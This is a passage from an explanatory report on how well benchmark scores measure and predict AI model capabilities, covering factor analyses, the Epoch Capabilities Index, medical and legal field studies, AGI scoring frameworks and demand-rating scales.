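4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first principal component. Its variance divided by the number of benchmarks is the share of the variation it explains.

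Researchers can then look for a second component that is unrelated to the first, and so on. Factor analysis is a similar method that also separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one.

The share of variation that the first component explains depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly their scores correlate. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. For a correlation of 0.5, that is 54% with twelve tests and 60% with five. With five uncorrelated tests, it is still 20%. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore not directly comparable.

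### One factor or several?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting the next word. The statistical fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced similar factors.

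Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the factor for predicting the next word (−0.50). Questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, were the only ones that the second method could not assign to any factor. Most of these early models were probably close to guessing on the LSAT, so their scores on it would predict very little.

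Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on their twelve tests all correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among tests of human abilities. A general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The general factor alone did not fit the data well, so they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

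They suggest that the general factor is stronger in models than in people partly because models don't get tired and can take very long tests, which have less random error. Another possible reason is that the tests were narrower than a full set of human intelligence tests. None measured spatial ability, and nine of the twelve used questions from MMLU. Burnell found three factors and Ilić found one. *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that such studies lack the range of tests that psychologists spent decades assembling for people.

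Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. Across eight benchmarks, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. They also used the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to forecast GPT-4's performance on agent tests, in which a model takes a series of steps to reach a goal. They report that the forecast was accurate and that programming ability mattered most. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because the forecast could have failed.

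More recent studies have also found a dominant factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took 156 models and ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023, and the first component explained about half.
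- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He thinks models are becoming more specialised, and he may be right, but the later group contains only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, a common factor would appear to explain about 60% of the variation on average, just by chance. Some of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated by then, which left little real variation for any factor to explain.

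### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same test. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

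score = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 2 and 3.5 and the same slope of 2. GPT-5, with an estimated capability of 2.65, would score about 79% on the easier one and 15% on the harder one. A model that took only the easier benchmark and scored 79% would therefore get the same capability estimate as one that took only the harder benchmark and scored 15%. Putting the two difficulties on the same scale requires results from models that took both benchmarks, or a chain of overlapping results that connects them.

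Ho's team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. As in item response theory, the scale has no natural zero, so they had to fix one benchmark's position on it. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The numbers have no meaning on their own, and the scale has no maximum.

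The researchers also checked the estimates against *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the others. Capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for scores on the science exam GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A combination of tests therefore predicted time horizons better than most single tests, although time horizons are themselves test results.

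According to Epoch AI, the index's highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

Progress has recently been faster than this trend. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with a score of 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Two months later, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. A line rising 14 points a year from the score of OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 would have reached only about 167 by then. This comparison needs some caution because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive. It has also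 changed its statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains.

A single number also hides differences between models. Astra's results on maths benchmarks matched those expected of a model with an overall index score of 170, but its software engineering results matched a score of only 164. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture capabilities and that they chose one for simplicity.

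The size of a gain is harder to interpret than its direction. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. A steady gain of 14 points a year is therefore better evidence that models keep improving than that they improve by the same amount each year.

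### General ability, or more computing power?

A common factor in models' test scores could reflect a general ability, as many psychologists believe *g* does in people. It could also mainly reflect how much computing power and data developers used in training. Models trained with more of both tend to do better across tests, so their scores would correlate even if the tests drew on unrelated skills.

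Good evidence supports the second reading. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built in the same way, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the first component by about the same amount. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors researchers extract are often proxies for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, allowing for measurement error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it no longer produced the dominant factor that had seemed to be a proxy for size.

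However, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) accounted for only about 29% of the differences in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample (a correlation of 0.54, squared). Parameter count is an imperfect measure of training resources, because a developer can train a small model on a lot of data. But Ruan's team also found that some model families gained much more ability than others from the same amount of compute.

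OpenAI's own figures are also evidence against a simple link between exam scores and pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models do this, and thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index rose from about 126 to 153. Most of that gain must have come from later training and from reasoning before answering. However, OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test the models on, and changes in how they split text into pieces may have affected the comparison.

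The two readings are compatible, since more compute could produce a general ability. For prediction, it matters more whether an improvement carries over to tasks that developers did not train for. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on everything, with a "contingent" world, where developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, but a high exam score would be a good guide to performance on an unusual task only in the deep world.

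Epoch AI cites the second component in its data, which it calls "Claudiness", as weak evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on this component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and maths, and Anthropic's Claude models dominate the top of the list. The component was only borderline significant.

The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 provide similar evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on them when it was near the top of the Epoch index, with 155 points. This is only one example, from a test designed to be hard for AI, and GPT-6 Astra's later success on the games is consistent with either possibility.

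### Can rankings be right when scores are wrong?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Dominguez-Olmedo study of test practice, argues that benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, and that a ranking can be reliable even if the scores are not.

His best evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but they stayed in nearly the same order. Salaudeen and Hardt went further in *ImageNot* (2024) by collecting images of different things from different sources. When they trained well-known types of model on these images, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

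The models compared in those studies had largely learned from the same training images, but language models differ in how much they have been trained for a given exam. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt therefore gave every model the same training for each test before scoring it. Rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely, and a single dimension explained nearly all the variation in scores. This supports Hardt's defence for models with equal preparation, but public leaderboards don't equalise preparation.

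The rankings of AI models on different benchmarks agree only moderately. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on two benchmarks. If the underlying abilities follow a bell curve, two such benchmarks would put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different fields (0.68) as between those in the same field (0.79).

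Even that overstates how well an exam separates close rivals. Epoch AI cautions that correlations tend to be higher when the models span many years, because almost any test ranks a 2025 model above a 2019 one. A standard formula shows the size of the effect. If two tests have a correlation of *r* among all models, then in a group whose scores on the first test are only *u* times as spread out, the correlation is

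*ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation is *r* = 0.9 across all models, it falls to 0.46 within a group whose scores have a quarter of the spread (*u* = 0.25). An exam can therefore separate generations of models well but still be a poor way to choose between this month's best two. The model that ranks first may also not be good enough for a job, since even the best of several models may be unsafe to use.

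### Medical exams and medical decisions

Models now do very well on medical licensing questions. If those scores predicted how useful the models are to patients, people who consulted a model should make better medical decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomised study led from the University of Oxford, tested whether they do.

The 1,298 participants, all members of the British public, read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), and the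 control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the models the full descriptions directly. The table compares the models' own answers with those of the people who used them.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

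According to a later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), people with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at identifying conditions. Participants often gave the model incomplete information and had trouble using its suggestions. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

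Bean's team found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. Conversation was only part of the problem. Even when given the full description, the models chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time, despite their success at naming conditions. The study is limited because its participants weren't ill and its models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details.

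Doctors don't automatically benefit either. Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to diagnose difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

The results from real clinics are more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. A tool based on GPT-4o read the clinicians' notes during each visit and alerted them to possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the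 study.

GPT-4o was also one of the three models in Bean's study, so the same model, with the same exam scores, helped in one setting and not in the other. In Nairobi, the tool did not depend on a patient to describe the important symptoms, and a trained clinician decided what to do with its advice. The studies also measured different outcomes, so they don't isolate the cause. But they show that an exam score is not enough to predict whether a model will help.

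A system built for medical conversation can also do well. For *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in 159 cases and consult either the company's AMIE system or a primary care doctor by text chat. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and its diagnoses were more accurate. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they don't usually work by text chat, and trained actors may give clearer answers than worried patients would.

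### Bar exams and legal work

GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but that was a poor guide to how much it would help with legal work. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic tasks such as drafting a contract. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a study in which Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers, or without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. o1-preview led to deeper analysis but also to some invented material, while students with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

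Looking up sources doesn't eliminate the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The tests date from 2024, so the figures do not describe current products.

None of these medical or legal studies can measure how well exam scores predict performance in practice. That would require exam scores and practical results for dozens of models used in the same way, but each study tested only a few, usually under different conditions. The studies show that a high-scoring model may or may not help, but not how the chance of success rises with the score.

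### Why prediction weakens at work

A typical exam question defines the problem and includes every fact needed to solve it, but patients and clients may leave out an important fact because they don't know it matters. Two exams can therefore rank models very similarly even though neither tests whether a model notices missing information.

Conversation adds steps that can go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient mentions the crucial symptom 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and the patient picks it out from the model's suggestions 55% of the time. The patient gets the right answer in 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.55, or 37%, of cases. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% would increase this only to 38%, while getting the patient to mention the symptom 90% of the time would increase it to 47%. A medical exam measures only the middle step, which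 in this example has the least room for improvement.

Long tasks can make small differences in accuracy much more important. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly in 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed in only 36%. In practice, a model may notice and fix its mistakes, and errors at different steps may be related. Still, this compounding may help explain why Claude Fable 5.2 improved much more on freelance projects than on Humanity's Last Exam.

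Most exams also treat all wrong answers alike, while at work some mistakes do far more harm than others. For example, one legal assistant might make four errors in every 100 tasks, with each error taking an hour to correct. Another might make only two, but one in ten of its errors is an invented case that nobody catches before it reaches a judge, which does as much harm as losing 500 hours of work. If its other errors also take an hour each to correct, the second assistant would lose the equivalent of about 102 hours per 100 tasks on average, compared with four for the first, even though it would get the higher exam score.

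## Can a better scale be built for people and machines?

An ability profile describes a model better than a single exam score, and one method of building profiles also predicts fairly well which questions a model will get right. There is much less evidence that any such scale means the same thing for people and machines. Of two attempts to build one in 2025, one starts with a theory of human abilities and tests models for each ability, while the other starts with test questions and rates what a person or model needs to answer each one.

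### An AGI score based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its mental abilities. Hendrycks also led the team behind MMLU. His co-authors on the definition include Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory the paper uses. As Krakauer observes, the debate about AGI had largely ignored research on human intelligence tests until this paper.

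The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises more than a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. It has three levels, with general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems or processing what one sees, and each of these covers several narrow ones, such as induction or scanning a picture. Most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory.

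Hendrycks's team adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The table gives the marks for two models.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit can't solve | 0% | 7% |
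| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
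| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, and in another it must draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The framework specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best test available for each task and judge the results by hand. This leaves developers no answer key to train on, but two evaluators may give the same model different totals. The marking is also coarse. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, including deduction, although its multiple-choice score on the bar exam was above the human average.

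The profile shows where the 30-point gain between the two models came from. Sight and hearing added ten points, because GPT-4 as tested had neither. Reasoning added seven, mathematics six, and memory storage none.

The score can't measure improvement beyond human level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so even a later model that proved new theorems would gain no points in those domains. That cap is reasonable in a definition of human-level ability, but it limits the score's use as a measure of progress.

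The human standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Plenty of graduates couldn't answer the sample question that asks for the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kxe*⁻²ˣ from zero to infinity equal to 1. An ordinary well-educated adult would probably score below 100%, so GPT-5 was probably less than 43 points behind such a person.

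### What the average leaves out

A model with a total score of 57% could be mediocre at everything, or excellent at some things and useless at others. Hendrycks's team gives the example of a model that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, and so would have a form of amnesia. They advise evaluators to publish the score for each ability as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should change. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, and Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in all of them. He uses a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise low scores:

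*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores in the *n* domains. If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is lower still when scores are uneven.

Suppose a model scores 100% in five domains and 10% in the other five:

- The arithmetic mean is (5 × 100 + 5 × 10)/10 = 55%.
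- The geometric mean is √(100 × 10), or about 32%.
- The harmonic mean is 2/(1/100 + 1/10), or about 18%.

A model that scores 55% in every domain gets 55% on all three. Fourati's final measure is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which is about 33.5% for the uneven model. For the real models, he reports 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the total in the table.)

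These low figures depend heavily on how zero scores are treated. A single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% corresponds to counting its memory storage as a millionth of full marks. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish that from 1%, but using 1% would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the final measure from 24% to about 36%.

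Fourati also points out that his figures are close to the models' results on some difficult tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak support, because the designers of those tests decided how hard to make them. With easier puzzles, the same models would have scored higher and no longer matched his figures.

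The stricter averages also treat every domain as essential. A deaf adult with full marks in nine domains and none in auditory processing would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 25% with Fourati's tiny number, or zero without it. The model with amnesia could have the same scores in a different order. Most people would say that the deaf adult has general intelligence and might doubt that the model does. That judgement depends on which ability is missing, so it can be made from the ten separate scores but not from any formula that treats the domains alike.

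### Does a human theory of abilities fit a machine?

Publishing ten scores avoids only part of the objection from different profiles. Nobody has to decide how much each ability counts, but each score still rests on the assumption that a human ability is also a meaningful ability in a machine. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups tests together because the same people do well on them. Models' scores need not fall into the same groups, and Burnell and colleagues found only three groups in them.

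GPT-5 gets nine of the ten points for general knowledge and none for storing new memories. People acquire knowledge by storing memories, so a person who knows a lot must be able to learn, or must once have been able to. A language model acquires its knowledge in training and then stops, so its general knowledge score is almost no evidence of whether it can learn from a conversation. Both domains are still worth testing in models, but we can't reliably infer one from the other as we would with people.

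Researchers also disagree about which human abilities are worth measuring in machines. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) say in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that working memory and processing speed are not very informative about AI systems. Those two domains make up a fifth of the AGI score.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that standardising a test on people doesn't establish measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing when a machine takes it. He also checks the claim that current systems are already AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, against several definitions of AGI. A definition based on task performance supports the claim, but the one from Hendrycks's team does not. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself,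 with no second rater, but the example shows how much of the dispute about AGI is over what to measure.

A better scale also has to settle whether to count workarounds. Models can make up for poor long-term memory by keeping a very long record of the conversation, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. They also say that long records take a lot of computing power to process and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Their view makes sense for measuring a model alone. Someone who wants to know what a finished product can do should count the workarounds, just as an employer doesn't mind if an accountant relies on a notebook. The choice can change scores a lot. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing how its software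 kept track of earlier moves.

### Rating questions by what they demand

The *general scales* of Zhou and colleagues start from the questions. Zhou also led the 2024 study that found models failing at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones, and a total score can't explain such failures. In March 2025 his team released 18 rubrics, each a set of written instructions for rating how much of one thing a question demands:

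- Eleven cover mental abilities, including attention, logic, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.
- Five cover knowledge: natural, social, applied and formal sciences, and everyday life.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty. *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared in published material, and *volume* depends on how long a competent person would need.

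Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and the rubric gives three example questions for each level. A 19th measure records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options scores 75%.

One of the team's examples is a logic problem in which every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The task is to say what follows about A and E, and the answer is nothing. The first two ratings below are the team's, and the third is an illustration.

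| Scale | Rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | Four statements have to be combined |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | The problem involves no beliefs or feelings |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | The letters don't stand for anything in nature |

A story about a girl who looks for her marble in the wrong place because someone moved it while she was away would get nearly the opposite ratings. Following it requires a strong understanding of other minds but no quantitative reasoning.

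Rating questions by hand would be slow, so the team had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. To check GPT-4o, five people rated a sample of the questions and discussed their ratings until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus, and the lowest correlation for any scale was 0.75.

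The ratings show that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. A civil service exam meant to test logic also relies heavily on several other abilities. A set of questions from the GRE and GMAT, two American graduate admission tests, rates low on every scale. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an April 2026 post by members of the team, reports that one model can score above 90% on some "reasoning" tests and below 15% on others because the tests' demands differ so much. Conflicting reports about whether models can reason may therefore both be right.

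### From ratings to an ability

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou's team works through these steps:

1. Give the model all the rated questions.
2. Keep those on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being studied. Otherwise, a model might fail a physics question because of the mathematics in it.
3. Calculate the share of correct answers at each level of demand.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to those shares, much like the curve in item response theory.
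5. Read off the level at which the curve crosses 50%. That level is the model's ability.

In natural science, 3,785 questions passed the second step for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every question at the top level would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would not change. Exam scores, like accuracy here, depend on the mix of easy and hard questions.

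The method also doesn't need a representative sample of models, a requirement that Sühr and colleagues saw as an obstacle to calibrating tests for AI. A question's difficulty comes from the rubrics, so adding or removing other models doesn't change a model's measured ability.

However, a model with an ability of 4.3 gets only a little over half of the questions at level 4 right, so it can't be trusted with them. Suppose its chance of success at level *d* is 1/(1 + exp(*d* − 4.3)), with the steepness of the curve invented for simplicity. The chance is then 79% at level 3 and 91% at level 2, and it reaches 99% only at 4.3 − 4.6 = −0.3, below the bottom of the scale. A steeper curve would reach 99% at a higher level. Anyone who needs reliable answers should look at the whole curve, because two models with the same ability can differ a great deal on easy questions.

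The 18 scales probably don't represent 18 separate abilities. Across the questions, the scale for forming new concepts has correlations above 0.8 with two others, although most of the scales are only weakly or moderately correlated with each other. Six of the scales predict models' answers nearly as well as all 18.

### How well the ratings predict answers

An exam score is little help in predicting which questions a model will fail. If a model gets 80% of a benchmark right, the best estimate from that score alone is an 80% chance of a correct answer on every question. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's ratings. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text instead, a fine-tuned Llama model and one based on the average meaning of the question's words.

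The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance that the method assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Average of word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
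| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success no better than the fine-tuned model, though they are much cheaper to use. Their advantage in accuracy grows as the questions become less familiar, as one would expect if they capture something general about difficulty. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the fine-tuned model.

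Prediction was worst for the reasoning model o1 on new benchmarks, where it would now be most useful. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The team attributes this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still often succeeded at level 5. Later models are stronger, so the problem has probably grown. The team proposes a second set of rubrics, from 5 to "10+", for questions that reach the top of the present scale.

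Microsoft says that the work has since appeared in *Nature*, and that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the original study correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. The 88% is also not directly comparable with the AUROC in the preprint, which was 0.85 for GPT-4o on new tasks.

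*Scales++*, a study by researchers at Thomson Reuters (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), provides a partly independent test. The researchers used 16 of the rubrics to choose a small but varied sample of questions from a benchmark, then estimated a model's full score from its answers to that sample. Their estimates were off by an average of 3.2 points when they used 0.25% of the questions on a public leaderboard, and by 2.9 points when they used 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, or about 50 questions.

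The ratings may not have added much to the result for Humanity's Last Exam, because a plain random sample of 50 questions would give an average error of about 3.4 points if a model's true score is 10%. The leaderboard result is better evidence that the ratings contain useful information, although the study mainly tested estimates of total scores. The study also used GPT-4o for its ratings, as the original did, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently.

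### Is a level 3 question equally hard for both?

The general scales partly avoid the objection that people and machines have different ability profiles, because they don't assume that a model that can do hard things can also do easy ones, or that a model good at logic is also good at understanding people. Each ability gets its own curve, which shows whether the model does worse as the demand on that ability rises. For attention, the curves were steep and similar across models, so the ratings track how difficult tasks are for those models. For knowledge of social sciences, the curves were much flatter, so the ratings are less useful for predicting which questions a model will fail.

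But each question gets one rating for both people and machines, which assumes measurement invariance without testing it. People wrote the rubrics and chose the examples, so the levels reflect what people find demanding. Some differences in earlier studies would hardly affect the ratings. For example, Tufino and colleagues changed GPT-5.2's result on a physics question by replacing one word, but a rater following the rubrics would see nearly the same demands for physics knowledge and spatial reasoning in both versions.

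Using a language model to apply the rubrics adds another risk. If GPT-4o misreads a question, it will probably also misjudge the question's demands, and other models trained on similar text may misread it in the same way. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with those of five people on a sample, which makes large errors unlikely for ordinary questions. This agreement gives less assurance about questions too hard for GPT-4o to answer, which are the ones that separate the strongest models.

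The most direct attempt to connect the levels to people is *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). It treats a level as a statement about how many people in the world could answer the question. Roughly,

*L* = ½ − log_*B*(*p*)

where *L* is the level, *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed and *B* is how many times rarer success becomes with each step up. If *B* were 10, a question that one person in ten could answer would be at level 1.5, and one that only one in a hundred could answer would be at 2.5. A model's ability would then have a plain meaning in human terms, which an exam score compared with a few dozen specialists does not.

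Human test results exist only for particular groups, such as the students who sat a certain exam, so the method uses a language model to extrapolate from them to the world's population. This is a bigger problem at higher levels. With *B* at 10, only about one person in 32,000 could answer a question at level 5, and no ordinary sample of test-takers would include enough such people to check the extrapolation. The human data therefore support the scale best at its lower levels, but the strongest models differ mostly at the higher ones.

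Version 1.0 of the scales covers only text, and only about 300 of its questions were suitable for measuring how well models understand other minds. It also measures only what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A model might be able to tell that a patient has left out an important symptom and still not ask about it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the same set of rated questions to try to measure such tendencies as well.

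## What have governments and international bodies used instead?

Governments and international bodies have mostly used expert judgement about broad abilities, or tests for particular dangers. The OECD has done the most to compare AI with people. It first tried its own tests for adults and schoolchildren, but found them poorly suited to machines. In June 2025 it published scales on which experts rate AI for nine human abilities. Non-experts can understand these scales more easily than benchmark scores, but the ratings depend heavily on opinion and describe AI as of November 2024.

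### The Survey of Adult Skills

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests reading and everyday maths in people aged 16 to 65. In 2016 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer the survey's questions. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports the results of a second round, which the OECD began in 2021. Both rounds collected opinions about what existing technology could do, without scoring any AI system on the test. In the second round, 11 experts rated the questions, and four specialists in mathematical reasoning added ratings for numeracy. The OECD counted a question as solved if most of the experts who gave a clear answer thought AI could solve it.

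The survey rates people and questions on the same set of levels, much as item response theory does. Someone at Level 3 has a 67% chance of answering a Level 3 question correctly. The table compares the experts' estimates for AI with adults' results. The ranges come from different ways of counting the votes.

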